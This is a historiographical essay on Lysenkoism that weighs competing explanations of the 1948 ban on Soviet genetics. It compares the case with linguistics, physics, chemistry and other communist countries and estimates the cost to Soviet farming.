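Nils Roll-Hansen gives more weight to the science. He writes in *Article Review* (2013) that Lysenko made small but genuine contributions to plant physiology, without which his career could not have begun. Vavilov described them to the International Genetics Congress in 1932, and a treatise on plant breeding that he edited in 1935 gave Lysenko's methods a prominent place. Vavilov praised the physiology but was critical of Lysenko's genetics from the start. He hesitated to criticize it publicly, hoping that proper experiments would eventually convince the leaders.

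Roll-Hansen doubts that Stalin's will alone can explain why a government so proud of being scientific rejected a successful science. He blames what Soviet Marxists called the practice criterion of truth, by which a theory was true if it brought economic and social success. In practice, politicians judged that success after only a short time. Roll-Hansen argues that decades of such judgments had badly eroded scientists' independence of judgment by 1948. *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* (Roll-Hansen and von Storch, 2010) adds that the leaders probably sincerely believed Lysenko and expected foreign scientists to eventually accept his view.

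This explains the early 1930s well, when well-qualified people saw promise in Lysenko's work. It explains 1948 less well. The organizers of the August session avoided the Academy of Sciences and packed the Lenin Academy, but they could have let the Academy of Sciences decide if Soviet biologists had lost their judgment. Many biologists could still tell that Lysenko was wrong but had no power to act on it.

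A sincere believer can also be careless. Stalin thought Lysenko was right about heredity and knew that Lysenko had made mistakes, yet he did not order an independent trial.

The American biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, both Marxists, published another explanation in 1976, which Young (1978) quotes at length in *Getting Started on Lysenkoism*. They look for a combination of material, political and ideological causes, rather than one man's power alone. The state needed more grain, and peasants were resisting collectivization. The government also depended on educated specialists from the old middle class, many of whom had opposed the Bolsheviks. Lysenko's peasant origins let his supporters present the quarrel as one between practical farmers and "lily-fingered" academics. Lewontin and Levins therefore call Lysenkoism an attempt at a cultural revolution.

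According to Young, Stalin complained in May 1928 that grain production had recovered to its pre-war level, but only half as much grain reached the market as before the war. Peasants on small farms grew more than 80% of the grain and ate most of it themselves, while the government wanted to export it to pay for heavy industry. Young also discusses the philosopher Dominique Lecourt, who argued that the leaders treated this conflict with the peasants as a technical problem and created a privileged group of farm experts and technicians, and that Lysenkoism became that group's ideology.

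These writers explain better than the others why officials wanted to believe in a quick remedy. Their argument about class is less convincing. According to Kojevnikov's account of Soyfer's book, many of Lysenko's active scientific critics in the 1930s were party members, while Lysenko was not. Young also overstates the significance of Soviet economists calling the cautious planners "geneticists". The word meant that these planners started from existing economic conditions and had nothing to do with heredity.

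### Stalin's edits and the critics' near-success

Stalin removed Lysenko's attacks on "bourgeois" biology from the speech. He should have approved of them if party ideology had determined the outcome, as Soyfer thought. Soviet ideology was also flexible, and Marxism cannot have dictated all three of the positions that Kojevnikov (2020) describes in *Toward a Post-Cold War Historiography*. Around 1930, Soviet Marxists condemned Lamarckism, the school most closely associated with the inheritance of acquired characteristics. They accepted a version of it by 1948, and molecular biology after 1964.

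The edits fit both Medvedev's emphasis on Stalin's personal role and Roll-Hansen's view that Stalin thought the theory was true for everyone. They are also some evidence for Krementsov's account. Lysenko had included the class language because scientists had learned that leaders liked it, but this time he misjudged what Stalin wanted.

Historians disagree more sharply about whether Lysenko's critics could have won. Krementsov writes that by mid-1947 they had gained ground despite his resistance. Borinskaya and colleagues argue that Lysenko was certain to win, because the Cold War put anyone with Western friends under suspicion. Stalin's letter of October 1947 supports their view, because it shows he had already sided with Lysenko. But the party's head of science still criticized Lysenko the following April, apparently without knowing Stalin's opinion.

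The critics had therefore come close to winning over the party's science officials, though the agricultural officials still supported Lysenko. Without Stalin, the dispute would probably have led to a second institute of genetics and ended Lysenko's monopoly. This is strong evidence for the top-down explanation of what happened in August 1948. Kojevnikov is right that participants in such disputes often could not know how they would end, but in this one Stalin had the final say and had already made up his mind.

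### The geneticists' appeals to the party

Geneticists also took their case to the party. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, Lysenko's opponents started both of the big pre-war debates. The second, in October 1939, followed a letter from a group of geneticists to Andrei Zhdanov. Party philosophers judged the debate. They rebuked Lysenko for using his posts against his opponents, but agreed with him that genetics was impractical and contrary to Darwin.

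Both sides adapted their arguments to Soviet foreign policy. In 1936 Lysenko's group called genetics "fascist," and the geneticists advertised their opposition to fascism. After the pact with Germany in August 1939, Lysenko dropped the accusation and the geneticists said less about fascism.

In 1945 Zhebrak asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko. They translated his main work on heredity so that others could judge it, and wrote a book-length critique and more than a dozen articles and reviews. The campaign impressed Soviet officials while the wartime alliance lasted. After relations broke down in the summer of 1947, Lysenko's side used this foreign support as evidence of disloyalty. Lysenko was not the only one writing to Stalin in the spring of 1948. Kojevnikov also cites a letter of 6 May, apparently from the geneticist Alikhanian.

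By making these appeals, geneticists accepted the party as a judge of biology, which made it harder to object when it ruled against them. But they mostly asked for an institute of their own and open debate, while Lysenko asked the state to act against his opponents. They also had no one else to appeal to. When one party controls every post and laboratory, a scientist who refuses to appeal to it leaves the decision to rivals who do. The appeals are therefore better evidence of the effect of having a single sponsor than of the geneticists' ambition.

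### Other disciplines

A consistent ideological purge should have had similar effects in different fields. The party itself claimed five great successes in such discussions, which Kojevnikov describes:

| Field and date | Subject of the dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, 1947 | Aleksandrov's textbook | Aleksandrov lost his party post but became director of the Institute of Philosophy |
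| Biology, 1948 | Classical genetics | The state banned it |
| Linguistics, 1950 | Nikolai Marr's theory, the official doctrine | Stalin condemned it, and linguists returned to the approach used abroad |
| Physiology, 1950 | Orbeli's control of Pavlov's institutes | Other pupils of Pavlov took over |
| Political economy, 1951 | A plan for a textbook | The meeting apparently passed no resolution; Stalin wrote a book of his own |

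Linguistics is the most informative case. Marr rejected the view that languages such as Russian, Greek and Hindi descend from a common ancestor. He thought languages had started out separate, were gradually mixing, and passed through stages that matched the development of society. His school had won control of the field by about 1930. After Marr died in 1934, its new leader tolerated other approaches as long as people showed respect for the theory.

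The tolerance ended after August 1948, when ambitious deputy directors used the biology session as a model for attacking linguists who disagreed with Marr. During 1949 the deputy directors forced these linguists to recant, one institute after another. The education ministry changed the curriculum, and the Academy of Sciences corrected its institutes' research plans. The party's propaganda department was willing to host a meeting to settle the matter, with only Marr's supporters invited.

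On 10 April 1950 the leaders of Soviet Georgia presented Stalin with a new Georgian dictionary and introduced him to its editor, Arnold Chikobava, one of Marr's few remaining open critics. Stalin asked him to write down his views. *Pravda* printed them on 9 May and then published articles for and against Marr every Tuesday. In the seventh week it ran an article by Stalin, who admitted that he was no linguist and rejected Marr's theory. The leaders of Marr's school lost their administrative posts but kept working as ordinary scholars.

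Marr's followers had nearly made their theory official doctrine with routine help from officials and no known order from Stalin. This is the best evidence for the bottom-up explanation. *Why dogma into science won't go* (Times Higher Education, 2005) draws the usual moral from the Lysenko story, that the state should pay for research and then leave researchers alone. Marr's case is a problem for that moral, because by 1950 leaving the linguists alone would have left his followers in charge.

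But Stalin could still reverse their work with one article. Linguists then wrote hundreds of articles praising "Stalin's doctrine on language". Their new doctrine was much closer to the truth, but they had again deferred to political authority instead of evidence.

### Joravsky's criticisms of Krementsov and Kojevnikov

Krementsov holds that Stalin's government chose pragmatically between science and ideology. *The problem of Lysenkoism*, an essay in *Annals of Science*, disputes this, citing Joravsky's 1997 *Nature* review of Krementsov's book, and treats practicality as an ideological concept too, citing Joravsky's earlier work. The objection is a good one, because a purely practical government would have compared harvests, while Soviet officials often called a scientist practical for promising quick results and coming from the right background.

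Kojevnikov makes almost the opposite criticism of Krementsov, who thinks the party meant the August 1948 session to show scientists that it now decided which theories were correct. Kojevnikov thinks this claim generalizes from biology alone and exaggerates how far the party had a plan. Krementsov is only partly a bottom-up historian, because he describes scientists manoeuvring before and after 1948 but sees that year's decision as coming from above.

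Joravsky welcomed Kojevnikov's study of rituals but thought it neglected moral differences between people, since some scientists protested while others merely played along. Kojevnikov replied that he had postponed moral judgment because historians first need to know what roles people had to play. Without this knowledge, one early Western observer had mistaken Aleksandrov, a party official defending his career, for a brave liberal.

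Joravsky also argued that Stalin's intervention in linguistics in 1950 marked a change of policy, as the leaders partly recognized that they had been defeating themselves. Kojevnikov saw it as the same kind of party discussion with a better result. The physiology session, only weeks later, supports Kojevnikov, because it replaced one monopoly with another. However, Pollock found that the leadership did give more weight to scientific truth in Stalin's last years, so Joravsky may have been right about the direction of change but wrong about how sudden it was.

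Joravsky and Kojevnikov disagreed most about standards. Joravsky compared Soviet research with the norms of world science. Kojevnikov answered that sociologists had not found those norms fully at work in any country, so historians should compare the rituals of different academic cultures, such as American ones during the Cold War. This advice is useful for studying meetings, but it does not help settle whether a theory is true.

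### Lysenko as a forerunner of epigenetics

Some recent Russian writers reject the premise, shared by all these historians, that Lysenko was wrong about heredity. *A rise in nationalism in Putin's Russia threatens the country's science again*, published in The Conversation, reports that the historian Loren Graham found dozens of publications praising Lysenko. Many argue that epigenetics has proved him right. Epigenetics is the study of chemical marks on DNA and the proteins around it that switch genes on or off without changing the genes themselves. Cells can copy these marks when they divide, and a few marks pass from parents to offspring.

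Vernalization does work this way, but modern research contradicts what Lysenko concluded from it. Cold leaves marks on genes that control flowering, and the marks are still there weeks after the winter. The plant resets them when it produces seed, so the geneticists were right that the next generation needs cold again. Epigenetic marks also act on genes, whose existence Lysenko denied.

Borinskaya and colleagues describe three books in this movement. In his, published in 2014, Lev Zhivotovsky defends Lysenko's farming methods, calls him a pioneer of epigenetics and says the geneticists contributed to what happened in 1948. Petr Kononkov, a former student of Lysenko's, published his the same year with support from a Ministry of Culture programme. He credits Lysenko with saving the country from famine and calls geneticists national traitors. The entomologist Anatolii Shatalkin accepts that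 the August session was destructive, but blames party ideologists, British and American scientists and the US State Department for setting the two sides against each other.

Russian geneticists and historians responded in many critical publications. Borinskaya and colleagues accuse Zhivotovsky of ignoring facts and distorting quotations. Zhivotovsky writes, for example, that geneticists of the 1920s and early 1930s thought genes determined every trait and the environment merely fed the organism. Borinskaya and colleagues cite as a counterexample Muller's 1926 work on X-rays, which are part of the environment. They link the movement to nostalgia for Stalin, anti-Western politics and the declining status of science. The campaign against Vavilov's reputation also followed attempts by officials to take his institute's main building and use its experimental land for private mansions. The scientific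 claims are false because they contradict the biology of vernalization, whatever the motives behind them.

Zhivotovsky and Shatalkin are right that geneticists appealed to the party and that Western scientists campaigned against Lysenko. But the Western scientists joined in because Soviet geneticists had asked them to, and neither group asked the state to ban Michurinist biology or to dismiss everyone who taught it.

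### Would removing the dictator have removed the danger?

The explanations are mostly compatible because they apply to different stages. Officials in Ukraine, journalists and Vavilov helped make Lysenko important before Stalin played any known part. Competing scientists then repeatedly took the dispute to the party. Stalin decided it in 1948, and the fear he had created made most biologists submit. But historians disagree about whether the party was following a plan and how much its ideology mattered. On both points, the varied results in other disciplines support Kojevnikov's view.

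Lysenko stayed influential for another 11 years after Stalin died in March 1953, mostly under the milder Khrushchev. If Stalin was mainly to blame, as Medvedev argued, Lysenko should have lost power soon after Stalin's death. The error could therefore persist without a ruler as violent as Stalin. Soyfer's remedy, an end to party control of science, fits these years better.

Krementsov's and Kojevnikov's work suggests that even this might not be enough. Scientists who all depend on one sponsor have reason to take their disputes to that sponsor and describe them in the language it prefers. This could happen under a committee as well as under a dictator. With several independent sponsors, the losers of a dispute could work elsewhere. Roll-Hansen sees the danger in letting politicians judge theories by quick results, which elected governments can also do. He wants scientists to be free to explain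 unwelcome findings in public. Lewontin and Levins would expect similar trouble wherever a government urgently needs results and distrusts its experts.

Without Stalin, Soviet biologists would probably have escaped the 1948 ban on genetics, but Lysenko could still have won fame and an institute, and farms might still have chilled their seed. The main difference would have been that other scientists could correct him more easily. Marr's false theory of language spread widely without a dictator's orders, but in 1949 his followers could rely on a fear that Stalin's earlier decisions had created.

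## Comparisons with physics and with other communist countries

Physics is a useful comparison for biology because the same officials prepared a meeting of physicists modelled on the August session but never held it. The two theories at risk were relativity (Albert Einstein's account of space, time and gravity) and quantum mechanics (which describes atoms and light). According to *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999), Soviet critics attacked both theories for almost 30 years as idealist, too abstract and out of touch with practice.

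### The physics meeting of 1949

Physicists also quarrelled over posts. Those at Moscow State University complained that members of the Academy of Sciences monopolized journals, money and privileges, and the academicians accused the university of protecting bad science. In 1944 the university passed over Igor Tamm for the chair of theoretical physics, which he had held before the war. The academicians protested and in 1946 got their own candidates appointed as dean and chair, but both lost their posts within a year.

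The August session gave the university group an opportunity. Kojevnikov used archives to trace what followed, beginning with a draft letter of November 1948 in which the minister of higher education, Kaftanov, and the Academy's president, Sergei Vavilov, asked Malenkov for permission to hold a conference on idealism in physics. The ministry wrote the draft, and Vavilov added a phrase that gave the Academy's physicists a part in the meeting, unlike the Academy's biologists, who had no such part in the August session.

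On 31 January 1949 the Central Committee's Secretariat approved the meeting for 21–26 March. By then the organizers had chosen a neutral topic, the state of Soviet physics and the training of physicists, and had dropped a philosopher's talk on the struggle against idealism. The organizing committee's 41 long sessions were much less neutral. The university's side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as often. Its members searched books and lectures for idealism. After *Pravda* attacked a group of theatre critics in late January, they also accused colleagues of "cosmopolitanism". Their main targets were influential academicians, most of them Jewish.

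By mid-March the committee had drafted a resolution. It accused Lev Landau and Abram Joffe of servility towards the West, and Kapitza and the philosopher Bonifatii Kedrov of cosmopolitanism. It accused two other physicists, Yakov Frenkel and Moisei Markov, of promoting the idealist side of physical theories. It also asked for a national physical society, new editorial boards for the journals, and more money and graduate students for the universities.

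Kojevnikov found that nobody on the committee had accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism, although people often describe the meeting as a plan to ban relativity and quantum mechanics. He concludes that the meeting would have changed who ran Soviet physics but not which theories physicists could use. It could still have done serious harm, since teachers would have been wary of a theory whose best-known interpreters had just been made to repent in public.

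The committee reserved a hall and printed invitations for a meeting of 600 people, but the meeting did not take place on 21 March as planned. On 2 April Kaftanov proposed 10 May instead, this time without Vavilov's signature. Shepilov, who now headed the propaganda department, sent the Secretariat a brief note saying that the meeting was badly prepared and should be postponed, but he did not suggest a date. On 9 April the Secretariat agreed to postpone it, apparently without much discussion, and nobody ever set a new date. In October an official filed away Kaftanov's other proposals on physics with a note that the Secretariat had cancelled the meeting.

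### The story about Kurchatov

Physicists have a more dramatic explanation. In a version that Kowalski posted to a physics mailing list, Lavrentii Beria, the police chief who supervised the atomic bomb project, suggested to Igor Kurchatov that quantum mechanics and relativity should be purged. Kurchatov replied that the bomb's design depended on both. Beria told Stalin, and the meeting was cancelled. This story came from Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's assistant and biographer. In another version, Kurchatov warns Stalin in person. *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), a book review in The American Spectator, says that Stalin called off the conference and told Beria to leave the physicists in peace. *We can always shoot them later* (Baxter, 2009) repeats the line in its title but says only that Stalin "allegedly" spoke it.

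These versions disagree about who raised the danger and with whom, and Kojevnikov found no document to support any of them. He gives three more reasons for doubt. Nobody in Soviet politics, even in private, could argue that correct philosophy might damage correct physics. Kurchatov had not yet produced a bomb, so his own position was not secure. And the Secretariat made the decision, and there is no sign that Stalin or Beria was involved. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because officials did not record everything Stalin told Beria. But Pollock later studied the same episode and, according to Baxter, did not find an explicit reason for the cancellation either. Baxter thinks the bomb was the obvious reason.

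Kojevnikov's own explanation is a quiet manoeuvre by Vavilov and Shepilov. Vavilov was apparently at the Secretariat on 9 April to propose Aleksandr Topchiev for full membership of the Academy. Topchiev was the deputy minister who had chaired the organizing committee, so his election may have been part of a bargain. This fits the dates well, but Kojevnikov has no document recording a bargain. Golovin's story of a warning is also undocumented.

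David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, discusses a similar story in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Beria supposedly listed the punishments each scientist would receive if the first bomb failed, then used the same list to hand out medals. Nobody has found the list, and Holloway doubts it existed, but he still values the story as evidence of how the scientists understood their own position. The Kurchatov story is good evidence in the same way, since it shows what physicists believed had saved them.

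### Did the bomb protect physics?

The argument that the state needed the bomb does not depend on the anecdote. After Hiroshima, the bomb was "Problem Number One" in internal documents, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way, most of them in mining and construction. Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the weapon protected Soviet physics. Vizgin agrees, and argues that physicists deliberately used the "nuclear shield" in the 1940s and 1950s. The committee's records give this view some support, because Kojevnikov found that the accusers left people in the bomb project alone. They were not consistent, though, because the resolution named Landau, who was doing calculations for the project.

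The need for a bomb did not prevent the attack on physics. Time reported after the August session that Russian physicists had been safe because the country needed a bomb, but that the press had now turned on them too. The Secretariat dropped the meeting more than four months before the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, so if the leaders protected physics, they did so on the promise of a bomb that had not yet been tested.

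Physics had also survived an attack in the 1930s, before there was a bomb project, when Marxist philosophers claimed the right to decide what was true in physics and failed. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who reviewed Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, credits the courage of Frenkel, Joffe and Tamm and the absence of an ambitious charlatan like Lysenko among the physicists. Peierls accepts that the bomb protected physicists after the war, but it cannot explain why the philosophers failed in the 1930s.

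The government's need for a bomb is also a poor explanation for why physics fared better than genetics, because a sponsor's need protects a science only if the sponsor can tell working methods from useless ones. The government needed grain at least as badly, and that need helped Lysenko because it made officials want to believe him.

The important differences between bomb physics and crop science were how clear the result was and who checked it. A bomb's failure is obvious, while a small gain in yield is easy to miss or imagine. Many people would also say that a bomb's failure shows up sooner, but the bomb took longer to test than a wheat field. Kurchatov first expected to finish it in 1947, and it was not tested until 1949. A field trial of vernalization would have taken a few seasons at most.

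Beria also checked for himself. When Kurchatov's team started its experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. At the plutonium plant, he asked whether the metal was really plutonium. Anatolii Aleksandrov told him to feel how warm it was, and when Beria suggested that someone had heated it, Aleksandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool. After the 1949 test, Beria asked a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether this one had looked the same. Holloway heard this last story from the physicist himself in the 1990s, so it rests on one witness's memory. Lysenko's sponsors did not check his claims in a similar way until 1965, although the huge yields he promised from branching wheat would have been almost as easy to verify as whether a bomb worked.

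Soviet leaders also had detailed reports from their spies on how the Americans built a bomb, so they knew Western physics worked before their own physicists had proved it. American hybrid maize was comparable evidence for genetics, and anyone could read about it. But going without hybrid maize only meant smaller harvests, whereas Stalin feared the United States would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement.

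Soviet physicists were divided, as the feud between the university and the Academy shows, so unity does not explain why physics escaped. But the field was strong. Holloway stresses that the Soviet Union had built up a very good physics community in the 1920s and 1930s and could have made a bomb without spies, though more slowly. Soviet genetics had been just as strong in the 1920s but was much weaker by 1948, partly because the state had arrested or dismissed so many geneticists. A field's strength was therefore to some extent a result of earlier protection as well as a cause of later protection.

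Lysenko also differed from the university physicists in offering a rival theory of heredity, which he promised would feed the country. The physicists mainly wanted posts and influence, and they had no new physics to offer a minister. Vavilov could therefore work to delay their meeting without having to explain to Stalin why he was opposing a theory that promised larger harvests.

The most likely explanation combines these causes. The leaders had reason to avoid disrupting work on the bomb, and they had their own means of knowing that the physics was sound. Vavilov's position in the Academy then made it possible for someone to quietly drop the meeting. There is good evidence for each of these conditions but poor evidence for what decided the matter on 9 April.

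### Chemistry and cybernetics

Chemists did hold their meeting, in June 1951, and condemned the theory of resonance, which describes some molecules as a blend of several structures, none of which exists on its own. Critics called the theory idealist because the structures were fictions. Gennadii Chelintsev had led the attack and proposed his own theory as a replacement, but the meeting rejected that too. Pechenkin counts Chelintsev among the scientists who used the campaigns to advance their own priorities. He concludes that the campaigns in physics and chemistry, unlike Lysenko's, did not destroy much research, although they encouraged conformism and narrowed what people studied.

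Chelintsev's failure in chemistry qualifies Peierls's explanation, because it shows that an ambitious outsider is not enough to ruin a science. Chelintsev could have become chemistry's Lysenko, but he had no sponsor like Stalin and most chemists opposed him.

In the early 1950s Soviet writers attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and a philosophical dictionary repeated the charge in 1954. Meanwhile Soviet engineers were building computers, and physicists used one for calculations on the hydrogen bomb they tested in November 1955. That same year the country's main philosophical journal printed a defence of cybernetics by two mathematicians and a military computing specialist, and the subject soon became respectable.

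The state had condemned the theory while paying for the machines. Something similar happened in physics. With Vavilov's encouragement, Markov had published a defence of complementarity, Niels Bohr's view that some descriptions of a particle, such as wave and particle, exclude each other but are both needed. In April 1949, just as the Secretariat dropped the meeting, the same philosophical journal printed a set of replies and declared Markov wrong. The need for a device protected the equations that engineers used much more than it did free discussion of what they meant.

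### Lukianenko's wheat

Even in farming, scientists could sometimes follow one theory in public and another in the field. Pavel Lukianenko, the breeder in Krasnodar who told the August session that he relied on Michurinist biology, went on to produce some of the most successful wheats in the world. These were semi-dwarf wheats, whose short stems make them less likely than tall wheat to fall over under a heavy ear, especially on well-fertilized soil, so farmers can harvest more.

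Lukianenko bred these plants by crossing local wheats with foreign ones, including an Argentine variety descended partly from short Japanese wheats, and selecting the best lines over several seasons. His most famous variety, Bezostaya 1, reached farms in 1959, while Khrushchev was still supporting Lysenko, and eventually covered more than 10 million hectares in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov take his work as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less complete than historians had thought.

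Michurin had also crossed distantly related plants, which made it easier for Lukianenko to call his method Michurinist. The label made no difference to how the genes were inherited. The country also still had the state system for testing new varieties, which, as Borinskaya and colleagues note, Nikolai Vavilov had organized. Such a system tests a new wheat against existing ones on the same plots, whereas Lysenko's cultivation methods had reached farms through decrees and questionnaires.

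The disguise would not have worked for everyone. A breeder could cross wheats without mentioning genes, but a laboratory that studied mutations in fruit flies could not describe its work in Michurinist terms, and it lost its flies and its staff. Lukianenko's case suggests that official doctrine harmed teaching and basic research more than breeding, at least where breeders could keep using older methods. It offers little evidence about breeders who tried the same thing and failed, or who believed what they professed.

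### The other communist countries

Borinskaya and colleagues connect the August session with Stalin's effort to control science throughout the Eastern Bloc. Communist governments there and in China took up Lysenko's doctrine within a few years, but some enforced it more strictly than others, and they dropped it at different times. The dates below are approximate because most countries introduced and abandoned the doctrine in stages.

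| Country | Doctrine takes hold | Genetics returns | Local circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | About 1950, mainly in teaching | Research never stopped | A powerful geneticist; an open border until 1961 |
| Poland | 1949 | From 1956 | Political upheaval in 1956; mostly private farms |
| Hungary | 1949 | Gradually after 1956 | Soviet troops crushed a revolt in 1956 |
| Czechoslovakia | 1948–50 | Mid-1960s | No comparable upheaval in 1956 |
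| Romania | 1948–49 | Mid-1960s | Leaders were distancing themselves from Moscow |
| China | 1949–52 | Partly from 1956 | Mao Zedong briefly encouraged debate |

East Germany is the most surprising case, because Soviet troops occupied it and its leaders depended heavily on Moscow. The geneticist Hans Stubbe ran a large institute for crop plants at Gatersleben and from 1951 also headed the country's academy of agricultural sciences, a post like Lysenko's in Moscow. Lysenko taught that grafting one plant onto another could mix their heredity. Stubbe's institute tested this with many grafted tomatoes, found no inherited change, and published the result in 1954. The party had reason not to punish him, because until the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, a dismissed scientist could take a train to West Berlin, and many professionals were already leaving.

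In Poland, the geneticist Wacław Gajewski also refused to accept the doctrine. He lost the right to teach genetics, although he could continue some research. He probably differed from Stubbe more in position than in courage. The Polish government also had less use for Lysenko's farming methods, since it never managed to collectivize most of the land and could not easily order private farmers to chill their seed.

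In Czechoslovakia the doctrine conflicted with local history, because Mendel had done his pea experiments at a monastery in Brno. In 1950 the authorities moved his statue from a public square into the monastery courtyard. As late as 1958 they imprisoned Jaroslav Kříženecký, a geneticist who studied Mendel's work. In 1965, after Khrushchev's fall, Brno hosted an international meeting in Mendel's honour with official support.

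Hungary, like the Soviet Union, let practice depart from doctrine. In 1953, breeders at Martonvásár released a hybrid maize made by crossing inbred lines, a method Lysenko condemned. Formal respect for Lysenko lasted longer. A photograph printed by deJong-Lambert and Krementsov shows him speaking at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in 1960.

In China, party biologists took over the teaching of heredity after 1949, and by 1952 most universities had stopped teaching genetics. In August 1956 the party sponsored a conference at Qingdao where both geneticists and Lysenko's followers could speak, and genetics courses resumed. Because this change came from above, as in Soviet linguistics in 1950, it was easy to reverse. Ideas from Lysenko's school still influenced the farm campaign of 1958.

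Lysenkoism needed government backing to do lasting damage to research. Countries without communist governments provide partial evidence for this. Lysenko had supporters in France, Italy and Japan, and the French Communist Party backed him in 1948. Biologists in the party came under pressure to agree, but the party could not close a laboratory or dismiss a professor, and French genetics continued to develop.

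### Shared causes and selected cases

These comparisons are weaker evidence than six independent cases would be, because all six governments took up the doctrine under the same Soviet influence, within about four years of the August session. Poland and China relaxed it in 1956, the year Khrushchev denounced Stalin and Lysenko gave up the presidency of the Lenin Academy. Czechoslovakia and Romania finished relaxing it at about the same time as the Soviet Union. Local conditions explain some of the differences between countries, such as Stubbe's success, but much of the timing depended on events in the Soviet Union.

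Anyone who compares only biology and physics will overestimate how often political attention led to either a ban or a dramatic rescue. Kojevnikov points out that critics of the Soviet system chose biology as their main example because it best fitted their case. The press reported dozens of other critical discussions between 1947 and 1952, many of which had little effect on research.

The possible causes also tend to occur together. Soviet physics in 1949 had an urgent military use, a suspicious supervisor who checked results, evidence from abroad and a friendly president of the Academy of Sciences. Genetics had the same president and evidence from abroad, but no urgent military use and no such supervisor. East Germany had Stubbe and an open border, and nobody can say whether he would have kept his posts without it. Soviet physics in the 1930s comes closest to separating the causes, because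 it had strong institutes but no bomb project. Its main theories survived the philosophers' attack, but from 1937 the police arrested many promising physicists.

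## Estimates of the cost to Soviet farming and science

Lysenkoism probably did less damage to Soviet harvests than to Soviet science, because breeders such as Lukianenko kept crossing wheats under Michurin's name. Nobody has produced a reliable total for either. The damage came partly from farming methods that did not work, good methods that farms never adopted, and the years in which universities trained almost no geneticists.

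### Grain yields and the counterfactual

The cost to farming is the difference between what farms harvested and what they would have harvested without Lysenko. Nobody can observe the second figure, so historians estimate it using data from another country or period.

Soviet wheat yields rose less than American yields during the decades of Lysenko's influence. In the 1930s American farmers harvested about 0.9 tonnes of wheat per hectare, and Soviet farms 0.7–0.8. By the early 1960s the American figure was about 1.7 tonnes and the Soviet one about 1 tonne. The difference can't be attributed to Lysenko alone, because American farmers also had far more fertilizer and machinery and had not been forced into collective farms.

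Soviet yields had already stopped growing before Lysenko had much influence. *Soviet Agricultural Reorganization and the Bread-Grain Situation* (1937), a study from Stanford University's Food Research Institute, found that grain yields in 1933–35 were no higher than on peasant farms before collectivization. Merl puts grain yields in the 1930s about 15% below those of small farms. Neither needs Lysenko to explain this. By 1935 farms had lost nearly half their horses, and tractors had still not made up the difference. Merl writes that farms did not regain their 1928 level of pulling power until the 1950s. The Stanford study counts two horses as equal to one tractor horsepower:

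| Year | Work horses, millions | Tractors, million horsepower | Total, million horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 12.2 |
| 1931 | 19.5 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| 1933 | 14.1 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| 1935 | 12.0 | 5.5 | 11.5 |

Farms therefore had a fifth less power for ploughing and harvesting in 1933 than in 1929. They also had little reason to try harder, since the state paid so little for grain. Merl reports that yields of two other crops, sugar beet and cotton, fell in the early 1930s but recovered quickly from 1935, after the government raised their prices enough to cover costs. Lysenko's influence grew throughout that recovery.

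The years after Lysenko's fall are just as hard to interpret. Official figures show average grain yields rising by about a third, from 1.0 tonne per hectare in 1961–65 to 1.4 in 1966–70. In 1965 the new leaders raised grain prices, and fertilizer deliveries grew rapidly. These changes probably explain much more of the rise than the return of genetics does, because they could affect the next harvest, while a new variety takes years to breed and more years to multiply.

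### The famine of 1932–33

The dates do not fit the claim, common in popular accounts, that Lysenko caused this famine. While people were starving in the winter of 1932–33, he ran a laboratory in Odessa and edited a small journal about vernalization. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, he became scientific head of the Odessa institute in 1934, joined the Lenin Academy in 1935 and became the institute's director in 1936.

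The government had ordered farms to use vernalization in 1931, so there was some overlap. But even in 1935 farms reported using it on only 2.1 million hectares, about 2% of the land under grain. If all that land had produced nothing, the loss would have been far smaller than the grain the government was taking.

The farming crisis of the early 1930s helped Lysenko more than he contributed to it. The Stanford study estimates that the government took a third of the 1931 grain crop, or 40% of what remained after farms set aside seed. This was twice as much as it had collected in the years just before mass collectivization, and from a smaller harvest. In many parts of Ukraine it took 80% or more. When a collective farm delivered its quota promptly, some officials concluded that the quota had been too low and ordered more. Peasants left large areas unharvested in the autumn of 1932, which the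 study interprets as passive resistance. Merl blames the famine on the seizure of farm produce.

Lysenko was president of the Lenin Academy during the famine of 1946–47, so his advice could have contributed to it. But it also followed a severe drought and a war that had wrecked the main farming regions, and the state again took grain from hungry villages. No good estimate exists of how many of the famine's roughly 2 million deaths, if any, resulted from Lysenko's advice.

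### Lewontin and Levins on wheat

Lewontin and Levins looked for Lysenko's effect in national wheat yields and found no sign of harm, a result Young reports with approval. This finding helps correct the idea that Lysenko alone ruined Soviet agriculture, but it is weak evidence that his methods did no harm.

Variation in the weather makes it hard to detect Lysenko's effect on national yields. A standard deviation of 15% around the average yield is realistic for a country with so much dry farmland. With that much variation, if a historian compares average yields in the ten years before and after a change, the random error in the difference is 15% × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 6.7%. A loss would have to be about twice that, or 13%, before anyone could confidently distinguish it from chance. Lysenko could therefore have reduced the wheat harvest by 5% every year without the loss being clearly detectable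 in these figures.

Average yields also change when farmers plough new land. In 1954 Khrushchev began the Virgin Lands campaign, which planted wheat on huge areas of dry steppe in Kazakhstan and Siberia. If a country with 100 million hectares yielding 1 tonne each adds 30 million yielding 0.7 tonnes each, its harvest grows by 21% but its average yield falls by 7%, so either figure alone can mislead.

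Young writes that Lysenko also supported this campaign with a scientific memorandum and remained its chief scientific adviser, and that its disastrous results were among the main charges against Khrushchev in 1964. But Khrushchev wanted new land quickly and would probably have found another agronomist to recommend the campaign.

### What the bad methods cost

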